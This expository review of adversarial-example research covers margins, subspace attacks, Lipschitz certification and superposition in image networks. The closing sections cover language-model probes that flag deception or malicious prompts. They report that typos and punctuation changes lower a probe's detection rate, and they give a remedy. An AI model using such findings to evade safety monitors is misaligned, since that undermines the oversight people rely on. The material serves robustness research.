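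Such perturbations are easy to construct for a linear classifier. Subtracting the same multiple of w from every positive input flips the predicted class of each one whose margin is smaller than the length of the shift. In the four-point example, moving both class A points to the right by 0.11 makes the classifier with the vertical boundary misclassify them.

In *Origins of Low-Dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2023) extend this to nonlinear classifiers with two classes. They ask what share of the inputs on one side of the boundary an attacker can move to the other. The attacker can change each input differently, but every change must lie in the same subspace V and have ℓ2 length at most ε.

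The answer depends on the gradient ∇f of the score, which is the direction in which the score rises fastest. The theorem has several conditions:

- For all but a share q of the inputs, V contains at least a fraction α of the gradient's length.
- For all but a share g of the inputs, the gradient has a length of at least β.
- The gradient is smooth, so that moving an input by a distance r changes the gradient by at most Lr.
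- The attacker's radius ε is at most αβ/L.

Write m(x) = f(x)/‖∇f(x)‖ for the straight-line estimate of the margin. The attacker then succeeds on at least

(share of inputs with m(x) ≤ αε/2) − q − g.

The proof uses a single step of length ε against the part of the gradient that lies in V. If the gradient stayed constant, this step would lower the score by at least εα‖∇f‖. Because the score is smooth, changes in the gradient along the way can reduce this drop by at most Lε²/2, which is no more than half of it when ε ≤ αβ/L. The score therefore drops by at least εα‖∇f‖/2, which is enough to cross the boundary if m(x) is at most αε/2.

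An attacker can find a suitable subspace by scaling the gradients at many inputs to length 1, computing their covariance matrix and taking its top k eigenvectors. Dohmatob and colleagues prove that q is then at most (1 − s)/(1 − α²) for any α below √s, where s is the sum of the k largest eigenvalues. With s = 0.9, for example, V contains at least half of the gradient's length at about 87% of the inputs. If 95% of the inputs also have an estimated margin of 1 or less and no gradient is weak, an attacker with a radius of 4 succeeds on at least 82%. The smoothness condition is demanding here because the gradient may change by no more than β/2 over a distance of four times the margin.

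The attacker doesn't need to know the gradients if the subspace is large enough. Suppose inputs have 10,000 independent Gaussian coordinates with a standard deviation of 1, and a flat boundary passes through the origin. The projection of w onto a random 100-dimensional subspace is about a tenth as long as w. A typical input has a length of about 100, but a change of length 10 within the subspace can move it about 1 towards the boundary, which is enough to flip about 68% of the labels. Dohmatob and colleagues cite an ImageNet attack by Guo and colleagues that changes as few as 1,665 random coordinates out of about 150,000 and succeeds more than 98.6% of the time. By the square-root rule, the gradient's projection onto those coordinates is also about a tenth as long as the full gradient.

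The theorem assumes small margins, so it doesn't explain why they are small. Dohmatob and colleagues show that the required conditions hold for certain wide networks whose weights are random or have barely changed from their starting values, but not for fully trained networks in general. They tested their bounds on a fully trained network that tells handwritten 0s from 8s, and the measured success rates were always at least as high as predicted. The largest eigenvalue of the gradient covariance was much larger than the rest, and a single direction fooled the network on a share of the digits that grew rapidly with the radius.

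### Many directions around one image

The number of vulnerable directions around an image depends on the radius and on how one counts them. Suppose a flat boundary lies 0.1 from an image. Only one direction leads straight to it, but an attacker with a radius of 0.5 can choose 25 mutually perpendicular directions that each reach it at a distance of exactly 0.5. In general, with a margin h and a radius ε, the number of such directions is (ε/h)², as long as the input has at least that many dimensions.

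In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) use a stricter count. They find the shortest perturbation that makes the network misclassify an image, then the shortest one at right angles to it, then the shortest at right angles to both, and so on. With a flat boundary between two classes, this search ends after one direction, because every remaining direction runs parallel to the boundary. With flat boundaries between ten classes, it ends after at most nine, ignoring the limits on pixel values.

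On CIFAR-10, the search found 50 directions for each of 100 test images and stopped only because Paiton and colleagues had set that limit. The boundary must therefore bend around the images in many directions, which is further evidence against the literal form of Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation.

The table gives the accuracy of two ResNet-50 networks when the attacker may use only the first, fifth or tenth direction found for each image. Because both networks classify all 100 images correctly, Paiton and colleagues scaled the results by each network's accuracy without an attack, which is 95.3% for the ordinary network and 90.8% for the adversarially trained one.

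| ℓ2 radius | Ordinary: 1st | 5th | 10th | Adversarially trained: 1st | 5th | 10th |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 51.4% | 79.1% | 83.8% | 86.3% | 90.8% | 90.8% |
| 0.25 | 1.9% | 7.6% | 10.5% | 79.9% | 90.8% | 90.8% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 65.4% | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 36.3% | 65.4% | 73.6% |

At RobustBench's ℓ2 radius of 0.5, an attacker who cannot use the nine closest directions still fools the ordinary network on every image. Adversarial training moves the nearest boundary away and also reduces the number of vulnerable directions, leaving most images with at most one at the same radius.

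Paiton and colleagues also tried random directions inside the subspace that the 50 directions span. The boundary was usually only a little farther away in these random directions than in the original 50, and its distance grew smoothly and slowly as they added dimensions. This counts against the idea that adversarial examples are isolated points. However, they left out random directions in which the boundary lay beyond the limits on pixel values, which can make the boundary look closer than it is. They left out up to 60% of the random directions for the ordinary network and up to 40% for the adversarially trained one. On MNIST, where many pixels are already at a limit, the search found fewer than 30 directions for over 95% of the images.

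Paiton and colleagues criticise how Tramèr and colleagues (2017) handled the limits on pixel values when estimating the number of adversarial dimensions. The earlier method constructs perpendicular vectors and then clips each perturbed image to those limits, which changes the vectors' directions. When Paiton and colleagues repeated it on 100 MNIST images, no pair of the resulting vectors was exactly perpendicular. They conclude that the earlier estimates rest on badly defined subspaces.

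### How much of image space a class fills

Salvatore and colleagues arrive at far larger numbers, but they count something else. Their *perceptual manifold* for a class is the set of all images, recognisable or not, to which the network assigns that class with a probability above 90%. To sample it, they start from random noise and repeatedly change the pixels to raise the probability of the class, until it passes the threshold. They then measure how many directions the samples spread over with the *participation ratio*,

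(sum of the eigenvalues)² / (sum of the squared eigenvalues),

where the eigenvalues are those of the samples' covariance matrix. The ratio is 1 if the samples vary along a single line and 3,072 if a set of CIFAR-10-sized images varies equally in every direction.

For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the participation ratio was about 3,060, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. Salvatore and colleagues call this gap *exponential misalignment*, because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. Across 18 networks, the ratio fell as robust accuracy rose, to about 250 for the most robust. Random starting images also lay farther from the manifold when its ratio was low. From this they argue that adversarial examples exist because each class fills so much of the space that every image is close to it.

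However, a region can extend in every direction without being close to a given image. In the four-point example, both classifiers give each class a two-dimensional half-plane, but one has a margin of 0.1 and the other a margin of 5. Salvatore and colleagues support their argument with a model in which the manifold is an ellipsoid. As the ellipsoid's dimension rises from low to full, its squared distance from a random image falls from about 500 to about 50. The distance is then about 7, which is still about four times the largest ℓ2 length (1.74) that the usual ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 allows.

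The sampling method also ties the participation ratio to the length of the attack. Random noise varies equally in every direction, so its ratio is close to 3,072. If a tiny change is enough to make a network label noise a frog, the resulting samples are still almost pure noise and keep nearly the same ratio. Changing a robust network's label takes a longer change, which leaves more of a common pattern in the samples. The correlation between dimension and distance may therefore come partly from the sampling method. The ratio also does not determine robustness on its own, since one network with a robust accuracy of 43.2% still had a ratio of 3,016 for frogs.

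### Shared directions and local ones

A direction can be vulnerable because moving along it changes the classification of many images, or because the decision boundary is close along it at one image. Universal perturbations and the top eigenvectors of the gradients are directions shared by many images. Paiton and colleagues instead search for a new set of 50 directions for each image.

The two kinds of finding are compatible. If every image has 50 vulnerable directions, all images could share the same 50, or the directions could differ so much between images that together they span all 3,072 dimensions. Even a shared set of several hundred would be a small part of the space, consistent with Jetley and colleagues' observation that most directions hardly affect the class. The gradient covariance also leaves out most of the directions that Paiton and colleagues count, because it includes only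 the direction in which each image's score changes fastest. A few eigenvectors can therefore dominate it even if each image has dozens of other directions in which the boundary is only slightly farther away.

Random noise also lies mostly outside a 50-dimensional subspace. A random change in 3,072 dimensions has about 13% of its length in any given subspace of that size. If the boundary were equally close in every direction within the subspace and out of reach outside it, noise would have to be about eight times as long as an attack to reach the boundary. This fits Sutton and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10, where random changes flipped many labels only when they were allowed to be more than five times as long as the attack. The agreement is only rough, because their networks were different and real boundaries are less regular.

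The number of directions that images share is less certain. Jetley and colleagues' projections suggest relatively few for the networks they tested, but on CIFAR-10 Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found small margins across the whole frequency spectrum. Both results can hold if the shared directions mix coarse and fine patterns. A direct test would be to run Paiton and colleagues' search on many images and measure how much the subspaces it finds overlap.

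## Margins measured inside the network

The last layer of an image network is usually a linear classifier applied to features that the earlier layers compute. The distance formula gives this classifier's margin exactly, as a distance in feature space. To relate this margin to an attack on the image, we need to know how far a small change to the pixels can move the features.

### From a score gap to a safe radius

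Let m be the score gap at an input, meaning the score of the predicted class minus the highest other score. The label can change only once the gap has fallen to zero. If L is the Lipschitz constant of the gap, a change of length r lowers the gap by at most Lr. No change shorter than

m / L

can therefore flip the label. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, credit this result to Tsuzuku and colleagues.

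A gap of 10 guarantees a safe radius of 10 if L is 1, but only 0.01 if L is 1,000.

The formula needs the Lipschitz constant of the gap. If we only know the constant for the whole score vector in ℓ2, we have to multiply it by √2, because one score can fall while another rises. For example, a gap of 10 and a constant of 1 for the score vector guarantee a radius of about 7.1.

The nearest-class rule for r-separated classes fits the same formula. Its score gap is at least 2 at a clean input, and the gap's Lipschitz constant is at most 2/r, which gives the safe radius of r.

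L is hard to find for an ordinary network. A simple upper bound, the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants, can be far too large. Suppose one layer multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a constant of 10, so the bound is 100, but the two layers together return their input unchanged, so their true constant is 1. With ten such pairs, the bound is 10²⁰ and the true constant is still 1. Zhang and colleagues call the numerical bounds for standard pretrained networks vacuous. Designers can choose an architecture that guarantees a small L, but the resulting networks are less accurate on clean inputs.

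### Guarantee and estimate

No attack shorter than the guaranteed radius m/L can succeed, but the nearest successful attack may be much longer. The simpler margin loss that Brooks and colleagues tested uses a straight-line estimate of the distance to that attack, which divides m by the dual norm of the gap's gradient instead of by L. That norm can't exceed L, so the estimate is never smaller than m/L. It can still be too large or too small, as two one-dimensional examples with a gap of 10 show.

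| How the gap falls with distance | Guarantee (L = 100) | True margin | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By 1 per unit up to 0.5, then by 100 per unit | 0.1 | 0.595 | 10 |
| By 100 per unit up to 0.05, then by 1 per unit | 0.1 | 5.05 | 0.1 |

In the top row, the gap is nearly flat at the input, so the estimate is 17 times too large. A local Lipschitz constant does better there. The gap falls by at most 1 per unit within 0.5 of the input, which proves that no change shorter than 0.5 flips the label.

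### Rejecting inputs with a small gap

Zhang and colleagues use the same inequality to detect attacks. Suppose an attacker moves an image by at most ε and the network now assigns it to class j. Before the attack, class j did not have the highest score, so its lead over the best other class was zero or negative. The attack can raise that lead by at most Lε. A detector that rejects every input whose top class leads by Lε or less therefore catches every successful attack of that size, whatever method the attacker used.

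The detector also rejects clean images with small gaps. With L = 1,000 and ε = 0.5, it would reject every image with a gap of 500 or less. For ordinary networks, Zhang and colleagues replace L with an estimate made near each input. This lowers the threshold, but they can then prove the rejection correct only for some attacks. On a standard VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, their detectors rejected every successful attack they tried within the radius, and they could certify 62–82% of these rejections.

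At an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, one of the detectors also rejected 93.6% of the clean images because, by its local estimate, their score gaps were no larger than an attack could have produced. After adversarial training, the detector rejected 32.2% of clean images and still caught at least 99% of the attacks.

### When the score gap ranks inputs correctly

Computing a score gap takes one pass through the network, while finding an input margin requires a search. But the inputs with the smallest score gaps don't necessarily have the smallest input margins. Suppose one image has a gap of 10 and a gradient of length 1,000, and another has a gap of 5 and a gradient of length 10. If the scores are locally linear, their margins are 0.01 and 0.5, so the image with the larger gap is more fragile.

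A network has *margin consistency*, a term Ngnawé and colleagues introduced in 2024, if its inputs are in the same order when ranked by score gap as when ranked by margin. The inputs with margins below any radius ε are then those with the lowest score gaps, so a detector can separate them from the rest with a single threshold. If two inputs are in the opposite order, no threshold puts both on the correct side for an ε between their margins. Ngnawé and colleagues reported strong agreement between the two rankings for most of the adversarially trained networks they tested.

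The simplest way for a network to have this property is for the gradient of the gap to have about the same length at every input. If that length is 1,000 everywhere, the score gaps rank the images perfectly, but a gap of 10 still means a margin of only 0.01. We also can't compare score gaps between two networks, since their scores may have different scales.

### Spreading the classes apart in feature space

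Placing the classes as far apart as possible in feature space might make a network robust. In *Max-Mahalanobis Linear Discriminant Analysis Networks*, Pang, Du and Zhu (2018) worked out the best placement and trained networks to produce it.

They assume that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The classifier assigns each input to the class with the nearest centre. (This is linear discriminant analysis, the many-class version of Fisher's discriminant, for equally common classes.) If two centres lie Δ apart, the boundary between them is halfway, and a random member of either class lies at an average distance of

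√(2/π) exp(−Δ²/8) + ½Δ(1 − 2Φ(−Δ/2))

from it. For Δ = 4 this is 2.02, and beyond that it is almost exactly Δ/2. For Δ = 0 it is 0.80, even though the two classes are then identical and the classifier is guessing. The formula counts misclassified points as if they had a positive margin, so it measures robustness only when the classes barely overlap.

The problem is then to place k centres, each at most R from the origin, so that the closest two are as far apart as possible. Pang and colleagues assume that the centres average to zero. The squared distances over all pairs then add up to k times the sum of the squared lengths, which is at most k²R². There are k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so the average squared distance is at most 2kR²/(k − 1), and the smallest can't exceed the average. Half the smallest distance is therefore at most

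R √(k / (2(k − 1))).

The centres reach this limit when they all have length R and every pair is equally far apart. Three centres then form an equilateral triangle, and four form a regular tetrahedron. This arrangement of k centres needs at least k − 1 dimensions.

For ten classes and R = 10, the optimal arrangement places the centres 14.9 apart, only about 5% farther than centres at right angles to one another, which are 14.1 apart. With 1,000 classes, the gain is 0.05%. Increasing R separates the centres much more, but R is a distance in feature space, and a network can increase it by multiplying its features by a constant.

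Pang and colleagues fixed the centres in advance and trained the rest of the network to match them. They reported that these networks were much more robust on MNIST and CIFAR-10 than networks with an ordinary last layer, even adversarially trained ones.

Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, kept the centres but changed the loss. The usual loss depends only on differences between scores, so training can always lower it by pushing the features farther out, which spreads them thinly. The new loss is based on the squared distance between an image's features and the centre of its class, so training packs each class tightly around a fixed point. Schmidt and colleagues had found that robust learning needs more examples. Pang, Xu and colleagues argued that, with a fixed dataset, a dense cluster of features might provide enough examples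 locally. They reported significantly better robustness, including under attacks adapted to the method.

That result did not hold up under stronger attacks. In 2020, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-evaluated thirteen published defences, including this one, using attacks designed for each, and circumvented all of them.

The four points from the opening example show why tight, distant clusters need not increase the input margin. If the network computes a single linear feature and the centres of A and B are at −10 and 10, the only feature that places all four points exactly on their centres is 100 times the first coordinate. This feature gives zero training loss and a feature-space margin of 10. But it stretches horizontal distances by a factor of 100, so the input margin is 10/100 = 0.1, the same as for the vertical boundary.

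A multiple of the second coordinate would give input margins of 5 and 6, but it can't bring the loss to zero because the points within each class differ in that coordinate. So among linear features, a loss that rewards tight clusters, like Fisher's discriminant, favours little scatter over a wide gap. A nonlinear network could also map the second coordinate exactly onto the two centres, but the loss would not favour that solution, since it depends only on where the training images end up.

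Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, attributes part of the vulnerability to the form of the last layer. Without adversarial training, a ResNet-34 with the usual inner-product layer lost its accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a very small ℓ∞ attack, while a version that chose the nearest class centre stayed accurate. Wang explains this by showing that a change in the features usually alters a distance by a smaller proportion than it alters an inner product.

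The label depends on which score is best, though, not on the proportion by which each one changes. The squared distance from features z to a centre c is ‖z‖² + ‖c‖² − 2z·c. If all centres have the same length, the nearest one also has the largest inner product with z, so the two rules have the same boundary and are equally robust when they use the same features and centres. The difference in Wang's test must therefore come from different features, different centres or a less effective attack. Wang also proposes a more elaborate version of the distance-based layer and warns that standard attacks on it would give a false sense of security.

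### More features than dimensions

A layer with d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another. If most features are absent from any given input, a network can store many more than d of them along directions that overlap slightly. This is *superposition*. Suppose each feature i has a direction vᵢ of length 1 and is present with strength aᵢ. Reading off feature j by projecting onto its direction gives

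aⱼ + (the sum of aᵢ(vⱼ·vᵢ) over all other features i).

The sum is called *interference*. It stays small on ordinary inputs because few features are present, and the network can suppress it by subtracting a threshold. An attacker can change many features at once so that every change moves the reading in the same direction.

If a network represents 100 features in 20 dimensions, each feature's squared overlaps with all 100, including the overlap of 1 with itself, add up to at least 100/20 = 5 on average (the Welch bound). If all the overlaps between different features are equally large, each is about 0.2. An attacker who changes every feature by 0.05 can then move one reading by 0.05 × (1 + 99 × 0.2), or about 1.04, which is about as much as a fully present feature would move it. If the directions did not overlap, the same attack would move the reading by only 0.05.

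This is the accumulation of many tiny changes that Goodfellow and colleagues described, with features in place of pixels. The gain again depends greatly on the norm. The attacker in this example has an ℓ∞ limit and gains a factor of about 21 from the overlaps, but an ℓ2 limit would reduce that factor to √5, or about 2.2. A gain of 2.2 is too small on its own to explain margins as small as those of image networks, but *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, by Gorton and Lewis, argues that the effect compounds because an attacker can exploit interference again at each layer.

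Gorton and Lewis tested the link between superposition and robustness in small networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. The rarer the features were in the data, the more of them a network stored. They trained 30 networks on data with different degrees of feature rarity and attacked each with a perturbation 10% as long as the average input. Networks with more superposition made larger reconstruction errors under attack. However, vulnerability dipped in a range where features shared a dimension in pairs pointing in opposite directions. Robustness therefore depends on how the superposed features are arranged as well as on the amount of superposition.

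They also ran the experiment in the other direction and found that adversarial training made the small networks store fewer features per dimension. The ordinary networks had about twice as much interference as the robust ones.

The evidence for ResNet-18 is indirect because nobody can count the features in a real image network. Gorton and Lewis instead trained sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's activations using a small number of learned features. The approximation was more accurate for adversarially trained networks, which they interpret as a sign of less superposition. In the network's last stage, the projected gradient descent attack raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351, while the one-step attack hardly changed it. They could not test whether reducing superposition would make ResNet-18 more robust, because they had no way to alter it directly.

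### Do attacks follow the interference?

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, built a task in which they could check the true label after every attack. Each input contains several numbers per class, and the correct class is the one whose numbers have the largest total. A linear network has to pass this information through a layer with fewer dimensions than classes. An attack counts as successful only if it changes the network's answer but not the correct class.

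The overlaps between the class directions predict which perturbation should work best. The attacks found by projected gradient descent closely matched this prediction, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the gradient of a linear network almost has to point in the predicted direction.

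Removing the compression is a better test. When Stevinson and colleagues gave the layer as many dimensions as there were classes, the network learned directions at right angles to each other, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded at any radius tried. The network's boundary coincided with the true one, so any change large enough to alter the network's output also altered the correct class. When they kept the number of dimensions fixed and added classes, robust accuracy fell.

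Their account may also explain why attacks transfer between networks. When the classes in the data were uncorrelated, networks with different starting weights arranged their directions differently, and 5% of attacks on one network fooled another. When correlations in the data led every network to nearly the same arrangement, 98% of attacks transferred.

They then inserted a narrow layer before the last layer of vision transformers, a common type of image network. Narrowing this layer also reduces the feature-space margin. Ten centres of length 10 can be placed up to 14.9 apart from each other, but this requires at least nine dimensions. In two dimensions, spacing them evenly on a circle puts neighbours only 6.2 apart.

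For each successful attack, Stevinson and colleagues measured how strongly it pushed towards each class and compared this with the push predicted from the overlaps in the last layer. They left out the original and target classes, for which the two would match automatically. The table gives the results for CIFAR-10.

| Dimensions for the ten classes | Ordinary accuracy | Correlation with predicted pattern |
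| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 58.7% | 0.89 |
| 3 | 79.0% | 0.81 |
| 5 | 87.4% | 0.59 |
| 10 | 89.3% | 0.16 |

The overlaps predict the attacks well only where the narrow layer forces the classes together. The correlation is weak at ten dimensions, where the network is most accurate. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary, and that other weaknesses may matter more in networks with spare dimensions.

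Networks can also crowd their features without a narrow layer. With stronger weight decay, which penalises large weights, the number of dimensions filled by a vision transformer's features fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Stevinson and colleagues warn that standard regularisation may therefore create vulnerabilities. In Tanay and Griffin's linear classifiers, regularisation instead made the boundary tilt less. The two findings do not strictly conflict, because the correlation measures the pattern of successful attacks, not how large an attack must be to succeed.

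### Which features robust training drops

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) studies the effect of adversarial training in Gorton and Lewis's small networks. Elimadi multiplied the values of 30 of the 100 features by 6 to make them strong, and the values of the other 70 by 0.2 to make them weak. The weak features represent the non-robust features of Ilyas and colleagues. At all four levels of rarity tested, the adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features and kept the 30 strong ones. At the two highest levels, the ordinary network kept all 100.

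The relative sizes of the weak features and the attack explain much of this. A weak feature never exceeds 0.2. The attacker's radius is a tenth of the average input length, or roughly 0.9 to 1.4, because the strong features account for most of that length. An attacker can therefore erase a weak feature or add a false one with a fraction of the allowed change, so storing weak features does not help under attack. This is another case of a narrow directional gap, with a radius several times the gap.

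On this account, adversarial training reduces superposition because it leaves fewer features to store. The experiment can't show how much of a real classifier's fragility comes from the weak features and how much from interference, because dropping the weak features removes both. Elimadi, an independent researcher, used a reconstruction task without classes and chose levels of rarity at which the two kinds of training clearly differed.

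### Probes on language models

A *probe* is a small classifier, often linear, that reads the internal activations of a language model. Developers use probes to flag deception or misuse because the model already computes the activations, so a probe adds little computation. A probe's margin is a distance between activation vectors. A user can't set these vectors directly, so the probe's robustness depends on how far a change in the text or in the computation moves them.

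Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured the effect of rounding, which varies slightly with a language model's numerical format and the number of inputs it processes together (the batch size). Khatri trained 768 probes on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters to detect spam or the sentiment of film reviews. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, changing the batch size moved the activations by about 1% of their length. At the end of the prompt, this flipped 0.14% of the probes' classifications but changed 2.1% of the models' choices of the next token (a word or part of a word).

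Khatri attributes the fifteenfold difference to margin. The probe distinguishes two well-separated classes, while the model selects from roughly 100,000 tokens, and the top two are often nearly tied. This explanation is plausible because both decisions use the same activations under the same disturbance, but Khatri infers the margins from the flips instead of measuring them.

Rounding noise is not adversarial, so the low flip rate doesn't show that probes would withstand an attack. If the noise were equally likely to point in any direction, only about 1/64 of its length would lie along a linear probe's weight vector in a model with 4,096 dimensions. An attacker who could move the activations by the same 1% in the worst direction would shift the probe's score about 64 times as far. Rounding noise is actually larger in directions where the activations vary more, so the true factor may differ.

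The paper is a single-author preprint from the company Wrynx and covers two simple tasks. Khatri expects safety probes to be more sensitive because they must keep false alarms rare on harder inputs, where margins are smaller.

When probes read the twentieth generated token, accuracy differed by only 0.31 percentage points between runs, but 2.76% of verdicts flipped. The flips went in both directions about equally often, so accuracy alone would have hidden many of them. Most came from differences in the generated text. Where rounding had led the model to write different words, 12.9% of verdicts flipped, compared with 0.15% where the recorded words matched.

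### Ordinary typos move activations further

David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, studied probes that detect malicious prompts. Typos that hit a neighbouring key rotated the activation at the mistyped token by 43 to 56 degrees on average. The activation's length hardly changed, so the rotation moved it by 73–94% of that length, compared with 1% for rounding.

The effect fades over the following tokens, and many probes use only the last token of the message. The table gives the rotation at that last token for Llama-3.1-8B, with each angle converted into a distance relative to the length of the activation.

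| Change to the prompt | Tokens before the end | Rotation | Relative distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neighbouring key | 10 | 4.7° | 0.08 |
| Question mark to full stop | 1 | 7.9° | 0.14 |
| Question mark to slash | 1 | 26.4° | 0.46 |
| A different prompt altogether | – | 34.6° | 0.59 |

Replacing a question mark with a slash moves the activation about three-quarters as far as replacing the whole prompt.

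David and colleagues then combined several common slips, averaging 3.3 character edits per message. With the threshold set to allow 1% false alarms, a linear probe's detection rate fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. Its ability to rank malicious messages above benign ones hardly changed, so the lost detections were mostly messages with scores close to the threshold. No one had optimised these edits against the probe, but David and colleagues point out that an attacker could easily make them on purpose.

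A small neural network using the same token lost 12.5 percentage points, about as much as the linear probe. The choice of tokens mattered far more than the classifier's flexibility. Probes that combined activations from the whole message lost at most half a point, because the slips near the end affected only a few of the vectors they used. When David and colleagues instead put a typo in every second word, the linear probe lost 6.9 points, but a probe that averaged over all tokens lost 16.8.

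For probes that read a single token, the most effective remedy was to add a fixed text of about 30 tokens after the message and retrain the probe to read the end of that text. Detection was then 99.3% on clean messages and 98.7% on those with the combined slips. The typos still move the activation that the probe reads, but much less than before.
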